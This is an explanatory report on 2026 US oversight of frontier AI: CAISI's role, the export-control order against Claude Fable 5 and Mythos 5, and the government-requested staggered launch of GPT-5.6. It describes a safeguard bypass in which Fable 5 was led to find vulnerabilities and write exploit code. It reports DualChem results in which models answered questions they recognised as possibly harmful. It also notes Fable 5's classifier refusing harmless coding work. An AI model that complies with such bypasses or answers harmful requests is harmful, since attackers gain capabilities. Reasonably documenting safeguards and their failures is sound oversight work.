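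On 25 June the House science committee advanced a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would put CAISI into law and authorise its funding, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. A basis in statute would make the institute harder for the White House to reorganise. On 26 June Budd sent his letter to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI work alongside it and publish its research "to the extent possible".

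### The institute's role by December 2026

CAISI continued to evaluate models inside the government, and in June it checked Anthropic's revised safeguards for Fable 5. Fall resigned as CAISI's director on 20 July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting director. A Commerce official told Axios that Fall's appointment had always been temporary. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks.

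In October the administration planned to bring three of the institute's senior officials into the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which relays a report by The Information. A Commerce official said that six months earlier Lutnick had invited the two men to co-manage the institute. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department and said the institute's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI. By then the institute was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

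Some public work on AI testing has appeared since June, but it does not resume the old reports. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in July NIST launched a separate platform, the AI Technology Evaluation, to grade models' performance in selected areas using exclusive data.

In late October Scale AI published DualChem, a test developed with CAISSI that consists of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses. Scale tried the questions on about 30 frontier models, which often recognised that a question could have a harmful use and answered it anyway, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The finding is useful evidence about safeguards in general, but Scale published it, and it was not a government assessment of a particular model before or after launch.

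An Associated Press story of 8 November, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), gives the clearest account of the institute's position. The institute was still not publishing its research and still had no permanent leader. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the institute's staff to report informally to a White House office. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The White House did not answer specific questions about the institute. By early December there was no public sign that the institute had resumed its model assessments, and its remaining role was to test models within the administration's voluntary framework.

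When the public reports ended, customers and researchers lost a source of independent findings about the models they use. Members of Congress, who began asking in August why the reports had stopped, lost a way to judge whether officials were acting on the test results. The loss probably did not remove a check on particular launches, since no known report had come out before a launch.

The institute's findings may count for more inside the government than before. Given ONCD's part in the GPT-5.6 delay, a worrying result that reaches Cairncross could plausibly hold up a launch, which a report published a month after the launch could not. Some people told the Associated Press that closer ties to the White House could also bring the institute prominence and money. Critics feared that officials would alter or mute its findings in deference to the industry. Both could happen, and without published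 reports, outsiders would struggle to tell a model that passed its tests from one whose bad results officials chose to ignore.

The British institute published its findings on GPT-6 Astra even though it is part of the Cabinet Office, so working close to the head of government does not by itself require this silence.

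## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

The Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, also controls American exports. On 12 June 2026 its secretary, Howard Lutnick, told Anthropic that it needed a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5, which the company had launched three days earlier. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) called this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

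Fable 5 and Mythos 5 run on the same underlying model. The Indian Express' *Why US has barred foreigners from accessing Anthropic’s Mythos and Fable* explains that Fable 5's filters pass high-risk questions about cybersecurity or biology to a weaker model. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic supplied it only to partners in Project Glasswing, a programme in which trusted organisations look for flaws in their own software before hackers find them.

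| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small group of partners. |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive tells the Treasury Secretary about a way past Fable 5's safeguards. |
| 12 June | Lutnick imposes the licence requirement. Anthropic disables both models worldwide. |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts a list of approved organisations, and Mythos 5 begins a partial return. |
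| 30 June | Lutnick lifts the controls on both models. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns to users worldwide. |

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) shows that the controls ended on 30 June and access to Fable 5 resumed on 1 July. Some accounts mistakenly give 30 June as the day access resumed.

### The day before the order

Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable 5 in the week of its launch. Its researchers found a way past a safeguard and notified Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials, who encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak but also said he was worried about the cyber abilities of all companies' frontier models.

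Accounts differ on how the subject came up. Herrera and Nolan's sources said Jassy raised it on a call arranged for another purpose. *The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*, a Politico report (Cai and Haslett, 2026), cites a person familiar with Amazon's discussions who said the company was answering the administration's request for feedback.

Some officials already distrusted Anthropic's handling of Mythos. The company had given the government a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that would get access to the model, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Herrera and Nolan relay these details from The Washington Post, which also reported that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls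 before Fable 5 launched. A source close to Anthropic said the company had quickly cut off a global telecommunications company when the government asked. Amazon's finding may therefore have determined when the government took a step that part of it already wanted.

On the morning of 12 June, Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and other senior officials met to discuss the model. A person close to Anthropic told Politico that officials asked to speak to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, at around noon and were talking to him within 75 minutes. In three calls, Amodei argued that the bypass was specific and much less dangerous than a universal jailbreak. Officials wanted Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time, and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

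Each side blamed the other for how the calls ended. *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), another copy of the Politico report, quotes a senior White House official as saying the controls followed "begging them for hours to work with us". The official said that Amodei asked for more time and information but did not commit to pulling the model, and that Bessent told him he was making a "bad decision". A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had no earlier sign that the government considered Fable 5 a national-security threat.

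If the times are right, the order came about four hours after the first call. Amodei had time to refuse a request, but four hours is very little time for a company to reproduce a reported flaw, judge how serious it is and decide whether to shut down its main product.

### Why an order about foreign nationals shut off everyone

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and a company may need a licence from the bureau before exporting a controlled item.

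The law can apply even when nothing crosses a border. If a company in California shows controlled technology to an engineer who is a Canadian citizen, this counts as an export to Canada, known as a "deemed export". The rule does not apply if the engineer is a US citizen or lawful permanent resident.

BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company without writing a public rule. It notifies the company privately, in an "is-informed" letter, that a particular kind of transaction now needs a licence. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public consultation. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

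Lutnick's letter of 12 June was an is-informed letter. The Commerce Department did not publish it, but Bloomberg obtained a copy. NewsTimes (2026), which carried Bloomberg's story, quotes the central sentence. Anthropic had to apply for "an individually-validated license" before any export, re-export or transfer of either model to any destination, or to any foreign person "wherever located". The requirement covered four kinds of transaction, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*:

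- sending a model out of the United States
- sending it from one foreign country to another
- transferring it within a foreign country
- releasing it to a foreign national inside the United States, including one of Anthropic's own employees

The letter threatened criminal and civil penalties and would stay in force until BIS revised or withdrew it.

The order did not bar American citizens and permanent residents from using either model, but Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. People do not show a passport when they open an account, and an internet address indicates only roughly where someone is, not their citizenship. An American business customer may also employ people of many nationalities. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic said that it could not reliably check users' nationality on the spot, and it therefore cut off everyone.

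Applying for licences would not have solved this quickly. An individual licence suits a manufacturer selling a machine to a known buyer, but the operator of a public chatbot would have to identify its foreign users before it could ask permission to serve them.

### Whether export law covers a chatbot

Lutnick relied on two powers. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. An export-control expert cited in *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Dawn, said the department had never used the first power before.

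The main legal difficulty, which Reddie raised, is that the model never leaves Anthropic's servers. BIS said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software in the cloud is not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought BIS lacked the power to control it.

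The Commerce Department could reply that access to a model also exposes it to distillation, in which a rival asks it huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument weak. The deemed-export rule covers the "release" to a foreigner of a program's source code, which programmers can read. It excludes the machine-readable version, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work back from it to the source. If that possibility does not make the machine-readable version a controlled release, the possibility of distillation is a weak reason to treat a chatbot's answers as one.

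Rozenshtein, a law professor, was more sympathetic to the government and called its framework plausible on its face. He suggested that some individual answers might count as controlled technology, such as those containing information needed for a cyberattack. The government would still have to justify cutting off every foreign user, including those making harmless requests. Rozenshtein thought it could do so only by showing that Anthropic's safeguards failed to stop the dangerous answers.

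Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for using the military-intelligence power against every foreign person regardless of country. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at LawAI, told Fortune that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court to strike down the order. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, while the suit was pending.

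### What Amazon found, and how serious it was

Amazon's researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. On 12 June Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company said the government had so far given it only verbal evidence.

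Anthropic later gave the same tasks to other models and found that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration.

Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had blocked such an ordinary task because its classifiers refuse some requests that are probably harmless. The company calls this a safety margin and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any previous launch. A user who gets slightly past the classifiers will usually get help with something in the margin, such as routine bug-hunting, but will still be some way from getting help with a serious attack. Anthropic said that Amazon's bypass fell within this margin and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

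Officials considered the bypass much more dangerous. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said it gave users the "operability of a cyber weapon". A White House official told Politico that the administration had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt it had "proof". The government's concern also makes sense in principle, because Fable 5's filters restricted access to a model that was unusually good at hacking. Officials could reasonably worry less about the first few flaws it found than about what someone else might find with the same method.

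In his letter, Lutnick instead emphasized the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials suspected that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House had not raised this in its conversations about the jailbreak and the export controls.

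Members of Congress asked Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, about the order at a hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said "It wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed the order to an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members pressed him on whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that this work belonged elsewhere in the department and named CAISI. He did not describe a CAISI finding from before the order.

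Most outside experts who spoke publicly took Anthropic's side on the technical question. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and specialists, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter on 14 June asking the administration to lift the restrictions. It is unclear how many of them had seen Amazon's report. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, quotes one researcher who had reviewed the findings. She said Amazon's team was "asking questions normal defenders would ask AI".

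Chris McGuire, a former White House and State Department official, said in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that he did not know how serious the incident was or whether it needed a fix within half a day. He thought that the national-security risks of such models were real and that the government's response had been ad hoc.

Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples were not dangerous, but weaker evidence that the bypass method was harmless. Showing that would require trying the bypass on problems that weaker models cannot solve and checking that Fable 5 still refused or failed. Anthropic's account does not describe such a test. The government has not published the NSA's analysis or any other technical case for the order, so outsiders have only detailed claims from the company and a few short quotations from officials.

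### The terms on which the models came back

Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by 14 June and met officials at the Commerce Department the next day, with Cairncross present. The first round of talks ended without agreement. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown later met Lutnick and other senior officials while Amodei took a hands-off role, which helped reduce friction. Officials told the company they would lift the restrictions once it addressed their security concerns.

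On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Brown that there were now "appropriate safeguards" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the exemption covered more than 100 US institutions, including major companies and government agencies. It also covered those institutions' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so no one had to sort staff by nationality. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that Lutnick could change the list "at any time".

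For several days, approved organisations could use Mythos 5 even though it had weaker safeguards than Fable 5, which the public could not use. Officials knew who would be using Mythos 5, but they could not know that about Fable 5.

In a third letter, on 30 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement from both models. According to *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026), he cited an updated evaluation of the risk of diversion and commitments by Anthropic. He reserved the right to reimpose controls if the company failed to meet those commitments or circumstances changed. The law firm Spencer Fane lists the commitments in the letter, and Anthropic described its promises in more detail the same day.

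| Subject | Commitment named in Lutnick's letter | What Anthropic described |
|---|---|---|
| Security risks | Detect and address them proactively | A new classifier, and a team to monitor reports of jailbreaks around the clock |
| Model releases | Work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future models | Earlier government access to major new models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff to help the testers |
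| Misuse | Inform the government of malicious activity | Prompt notice of significant jailbreaks and misuse, and threat reports before publication |
| Research and industry standards | None listed | Staff and computing power for joint research, and work on a shared voluntary standard |

The commitments in the official letter are conditions, since Lutnick gave them as grounds for lifting the controls and could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke them. But they are vague, and in the published accounts they neither set a minimum testing time nor require Anthropic to wait for approval before its next launch. Anthropic's own promises are more specific, and the company said they combined existing work with new proposals. Breaking one of those promises might anger officials but would not necessarily breach the letter's terms.

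The new classifier was probably a condition in practice, although published accounts of Lutnick's letters do not mention it. Officials had demanded a fix before they issued the order, and Anthropic trained the classifier while working closely with them.

According to Anthropic, the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. The company said the answers in the remaining cases may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. When a request is blocked, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8. The 99% figure does not measure how well Fable 5 resists unrelated jailbreaks. The fix also made the product somewhat worse, because the classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

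Anthropic said that CAISI researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". Because CAISI's reports have been halted, the public has only the company's account. If that account is accurate, the Commerce Department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards in place when the department issued the order. They could still have favoured a fix, since strong safeguards can have flaws.

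Not all former users of Mythos 5 regained access when the legal controls ended. Anthropic said on 30 June that it was still coordinating with the government to extend access to other Glasswing partners in the US and abroad. The government therefore still influenced who could use the model, even though a licence was no longer required.

### Whether the order was justified

The best argument for the order is that it got results, but those results don't show that the shutdown was necessary. By the government's account, officials asked Anthropic to repair a flaw in a powerful model and the company refused, but less than three weeks after the order it had repaired the flaw and promised closer cooperation. According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick said the government had spent that time making sure Fable 5 had "alignment" with US interests. Anthropic could have trained the classifier it used for the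 repair while Fable 5 stayed online, perhaps with a broader filter in the meantime. Officials seem to have given the company only a few hours to propose such an arrangement.

The order looks disproportionate if Amazon's finding was the main reason for it. Anthropic's tests suggest that an attacker who lost access to Fable 5 could have done the same work with models that stayed on sale. The government had also tolerated a seemingly worse weakness in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released although the British institute could not confirm that the model's universal jailbreak had been fixed. Officials could answer that a weakness in Fable 5's safeguards mattered more because the model was more capable. That is a fair reply, but it assumes the bypass gave access to those greater capabilities, which nobody has shown publicly.

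Amazon's finding also does not explain why the order covered Mythos 5. The researchers had bypassed the safeguards on Fable 5, whereas Anthropic had deliberately given Mythos 5 fewer safeguards and relied on choosing its users carefully. The dispute over the South Korean company and the longer partner list fits the inclusion of Mythos 5 much better, as does the fact that American institutions regained access to it first. Officials probably used one order to address concerns about both what the public could get from Fable 5 and which foreign organisations had Mythos.

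A third explanation is that the order was part of a wider dispute between Anthropic and the US government. The Pentagon had wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", but Anthropic insisted on excluding autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, which kept the military from using its models and defence contractors from using them in Pentagon work. Anthropic, the first US business to receive that designation, challenged it in court. After the June order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that events were showing the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out.

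Sacks denied any connection. He wrote that the administration valued Anthropic's technical capabilities and that the issue "should be easily resolved". Some of the evidence supports him. The administration had approved the first Glasswing list after the Pentagon dispute, and within two weeks of the order the White House asked OpenAI, which had no such dispute, to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Officials were evidently worried about powerful cyber models in general.

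Still, OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties. The difference may simply be that OpenAI agreed. Officials who distrusted Anthropic were also plausibly quicker to read Amodei's objections as defiance. A senior official described the objections in similar terms when he complained of the company's "recklessness", Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The feud probably made the response harsher, but the evidence that it caused the order is circumstantial.

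On the public evidence, the shutdown was an excessive response to Amazon's report alone. The case for it would be stronger if the NSA had found that the bypass reached more dangerous abilities, or if a China-linked group really had used Mythos. The government has not published evidence of either.

### Why testing before launch did not prevent the recall

Anthropic said that before Fable 5's release, the US government, the UK AISI, several private organisations and its own teams had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break the model's safeguards. None of them found a universal jailbreak. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the launch, but officials are not reported to have confirmed this.

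Amazon's bypass does not show that the testers did poor work. They had looked for a universal jailbreak, and by Anthropic's account nobody had found one by the end of June. A narrow bypass is much easier to miss because there are so many possible requests and ways of wording them. Anthropic had said at launch that it expected people to find some narrow bypasses, and far more people can look for them once a model is public.

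The episode shows that the tests did not work as a gate. A gate needs a standard for acceptable results and someone with the authority to decide whether a model meets it. Fable 5's testers had neither a published standard nor a veto. Their favourable results did not protect Anthropic when a private company's report led another part of the same government to reverse the launch within a day. A developer could conclude that voluntary testing is useful for finding flaws but gives little assurance that a model can stay on the market.

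In its statement on the night of the order, Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had argued for such a power, with protection against political favouritism, in an essay earlier that month. The position predates the order, though it is convenient for a company that has just lost a product.

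Rasser (2026) outlines one such process in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. A new agency would review frontier models for 30 days before release. If someone later reported an acute threat, the agency would have 72 hours to check the claim before imposing a temporary remedy, and would then have to give the developer a written decision within 30 days. A narrow jailbreak might lead to a repair and closer monitoring, with emergency restrictions reserved for the most serious cases. Rasser argues that the government needed such a process even if its technical case in June was sound. Officials and developers could still disagree about whether a jailbreak was narrow, but a third party would have examined the evidence.

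On 18 June four members of Congress, from both parties, asked Lutnick for his legal authority, technical evaluations and criteria for restoring access, according to *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026), from Rep. Sam Liccardo's office. At the July hearing, Kessler said the order had not gone through an interagency review and had not needed one. He expected more rules on frontier releases and pointed to the voluntary process in the president's June executive order. He added that companies that did not follow that process now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

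## The US voluntary review and the staggered launch of GPT-5.6

The voluntary process that Kessler pointed to comes from Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick's first letter to Anthropic. The order invites developers to show the government their most capable models early, and its text rules out a licensing system. Before the process was ready, the White House asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners first. The public got the model 13 days after those partners.

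### What the order asks of developers

The order, published as the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave federal agencies 60 days to set up a secret test of hacking ability and a voluntary arrangement for seeing models early. The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps defend civilian networks, were to lead the work. They had to consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the Commerce Department. The process has four steps:

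1. The agencies develop classified benchmarks, or standard tests, of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still working on meets that threshold. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
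4. The developer and the government work together to select the trusted partners who get early access, with the aim of making critical infrastructure more secure.

Only cyber capabilities count towards the threshold. A model that gave dangerous help with biology but was unremarkable at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

The order places the 30 days before the limited preview, though news reports often describe them as a period before public release. The government could therefore have a model for a month, and trusted partners could then use it for several weeks before the public gets it. The order sets no limit on the length of the preview.

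It also sets no consequences for a bad test result, no passing score for release, and no penalty for a developer that declines to take part or launches against advice. Section 3, which sets up the process, does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

That clause gives developers only limited protection. It restricts how agencies can use Section 3, but another clause preserves the powers they already have by law. Lutnick relied on export-control law against Anthropic, so he did not need authority from the June order. The order also creates no rights that a company can enforce in court, so a developer who thought the voluntary review had become a licensing system could not sue based on the order alone.

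Lawyers noticed a gap between the order's voluntary wording and its likely effect. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) describes the order as "voluntary in form". Mondaq's legal commentary *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* says participation could become nearly mandatory in practice, because a developer that stayed out would risk reputational damage and closer national-security scrutiny.

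### The signing that Trump called off in May

Trump nearly signed a very similar order in late May. The White House had invited leading AI executives to the event before abruptly postponing it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), the May draft would have let the government receive a covered model up to 90 days before other trusted partners, while some industry officials wanted 14 days. The signed order set the limit at 30 days. It also added the Commerce Secretary to the officials the lead agencies had to consult, giving CAISI's parent department a formal role.

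The length of the review matters a great deal to companies that release models often. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days later. Under a 90-day review, the government could still have been examining the first model when the second was ready.

Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) attributes the delay in signing the order to weeks of political infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the programme should be. The shorter review period fits that explanation, since it moved the order closer to what the industry wanted. But it does not show why Trump called off the May event, and the infighting could also have involved parts of the programme that barely changed between drafts.

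### From the preview to the public launch

When GPT-5.6 was nearly ready, the agencies were about three weeks into their 60 days and had no finished process. OpenAI had been working with the administration on the launch since before Anthropic took its models offline, a source told Axios, and the White House had been able to preview the new model's capabilities.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff on Wednesday 24 June that the company would begin with a limited preview because the federal government had asked it to, Schwartz, Palazzolo and Efrati (2026) reported in The Information's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI to Stagger Release of New Model*. Altman also spoke to Lutnick that day. Axios' source said Lutnick wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT 5.6 rollout now requires US government approval*,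 relaying The Information's report, adds that OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials. Lutnick still warned the company not to proceed until more agencies had signed off.

The preview began on Friday 26 June, the same day Lutnick let approved American organisations return to Mythos 5. About 20 partners received access, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). OpenAI did not name them. The restriction applied to all three GPT-5.6 models: the flagship Sol, the mid-range Terra and the cheaper Luna. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats all three as highly capable in both cybersecurity and biology, which may help explain why the restriction covered the smaller models too.

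CAISI tested the model before the general release. OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington, where they stayed to answer officials' questions, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026). Late on 7 July, the company announced that it would release all three models to the public on 9 July, and it did so.

Altman told CNBC on launch day that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its discussions with the administration. He described a "collaborative back and forth" with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials but did not detail the changes (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). They may have involved the models, their safeguards or the launch plan. His remark is good evidence that the talks affected more than the launch date, but it does not show whether the administration required the changes or only advised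 them.

### How long the delay lasted

General release came 13 days after the preview began. The company's announcement does not include the launch date it originally planned, so the delay itself may have been longer or shorter than 13 days.

If OpenAI had intended to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, the government's request delayed the general release by 13 days. The delay would be longer if the company had been ready earlier in June and had spent the intervening time negotiating, and shorter if it had wanted a brief preview anyway.

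Some evidence supports a shorter figure. On the day the preview began, Fortune (2026) reported that people would spend two more weeks trying to defeat the model's safeguards before launch. That work would have filled nearly the whole preview. OpenAI may have needed those two weeks of testing regardless of what the government wanted, or it may have added tests because it had to wait.

OpenAI probably would not have waited the full two weeks by choice. In a memo to staff, Altman wrote that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model" and hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later" if all went well. The review ended about when he had hoped, which suggests that officials found nothing that took OpenAI long to fix. A delay of up to two weeks is a reasonable estimate unless a planned date earlier in June comes to light.

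### Who made the request, and what prompted it

OpenAI confirmed that the government had requested the preview, but did not name an office. Axios' source named ONCD and the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president on science. The Information, as relayed by The Decoder, also traced the preview to talks with those offices. The request is well established, but the names of the offices come from unnamed sources.

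It is less clear how far officials controlled the list of customers. Altman wrote in his memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer". In its public announcement, OpenAI said only that it had told the government which partners were taking part. Altman then wrote on X that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea" but that he disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, a Reuters story. The White House official who later denied that the launch needed permission said that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

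Officials probably approved the partners one by one. Altman's two statements are better evidence than the official's because they describe this preview, while the official was speaking about releases in general. Altman could have exaggerated the government's role when explaining an unwelcome delay to his staff, but he repeated the point in public while he needed the same officials' goodwill. These accounts don't mention any customer that officials turned down, so the approvals may have been close to a formality.

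Axios' source said the government stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability, and that models "of that caliber" were getting this treatment. None of the accounts links the request to a failed test or a jailbreak. Officials seem to have reacted to how capable OpenAI's model was, whereas in Anthropic's case they had reacted to Amazon's report of a specific way to bypass the safeguards.

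OpenAI's own results made the comparison with Mythos reasonable. On ExploitBench, a test of skill at exploiting software flaws, Sol performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview while producing around a third as much text. Sol remained below OpenAI's "Critical" level for cybersecurity. In OpenAI's tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some components of an attack but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI acknowledged that such tests cannot capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools.

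### The arguments for and against early access

Reuters reported that officials wanted early access to the models to find threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before the models were widely used. DW reported particular concern that foreign militaries or intelligence services, including those of Russia and China, might exploit the software flaws that such models find.

The June order also tells agencies to help operators of critical infrastructure, such as rural hospitals and community banks, get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. If defenders can use a model before attackers can, they have a chance to repair their systems first.

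OpenAI objected that this kind of access process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including cyber defenders. Both sides were therefore claiming to help defenders, and whether a preview does so depends largely on which defenders get the model. If the twenty organisations make software that millions of people use, a single repair could protect all of those users. If they are mostly large companies securing their own networks, a small hospital gains nothing from the wait and loses two weeks in which it could have used the model. Without the partners' names, outsiders cannot tell which was the case for GPT-5.6.

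The two sides disagreed less about testing. On the day of the general release, Altman said government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". He expected the next review to go much more smoothly. He complained mainly about the government's choice of customers and the risk that a temporary arrangement would become permanent.

### Why OpenAI went along with a request

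Altman told staff that accepting the request was the best way to release the model widely as soon as possible. There are good reasons to think OpenAI's fear of an order like the one against Anthropic also played a part, but this is an inference, and Altman is not reported to have said so.

Lutnick had signed the order against Anthropic 12 days before he spoke to Altman about GPT-5.6. A similar letter could have forced OpenAI to withdraw its new models from every customer. Fable 5 stayed offline for more than two weeks, and Anthropic could not know at the start how long the shutdown would last. A short preview with a probable end date was a much smaller disruption. OpenAI, like Anthropic, had also filed confidentially to go public, which made an open fight with the government riskier.

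Anthropic's experience also gave OpenAI a reason to want explicit approval. According to The Decoder's account of The Information's report, the government raised no objection when Anthropic announced its release plans for Fable, but then forced the model offline within days of the launch. OpenAI could reasonably conclude that a lack of objection offered little protection and that launching with several agencies' agreement would be safer.

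The Next Web also suggested that OpenAI was cooperating to avoid a more coercive outcome. Kessler's remark about his bureau's tools was the closest an official came to confirming the threat, but he made it after GPT-5.6 had launched and was speaking about the industry in general.

Some of OpenAI's cooperation clearly did not depend on the order against Anthropic, because it had begun earlier. *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them* cites a person familiar with the company's thinking, who said OpenAI was unhappy about the delay but believed the approval process was temporary. The order probably did more to stop OpenAI from refusing than to start it cooperating.

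### A finished framework that stayed secret

OpenAI had described the preview as a stopgap until the government defined a repeatable process. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, the agencies later finished the framework for that process, and an official said companies would discuss it at a White House meeting the next day. The official gave no details of the framework's contents.

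Semafor reported in *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the framework's details before the briefing. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it.

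By September, a coalition of groups from the left and the right was calling for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) reported in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the White House had largely left developers of open-source models out of its preview of the framework. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September, and no official release or leaked copy appears to have surfaced by early December.

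The order classifies only the benchmarking. That secrecy is easy to defend, because if the NSA published its hacking tests, developers could train models to do well or badly on them, and foreign governments could learn what American officials worry about most. The order describes the framework separately, as something agencies would design with developers. Publishing its basic rules, such as how long a review lasts or who can ask for more time, would reveal little about the tests.

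Without those rules, a small developer has trouble planning. A large company that has attended the briefings can schedule time for a review, while a newcomer has to guess whether its model is covered and what happens if it doesn't take part. Developers of open models have an additional problem, because people can download the models and run them themselves. Once copies have spread, neither the developer nor the government can reliably recall them, so a review after release is much less useful.

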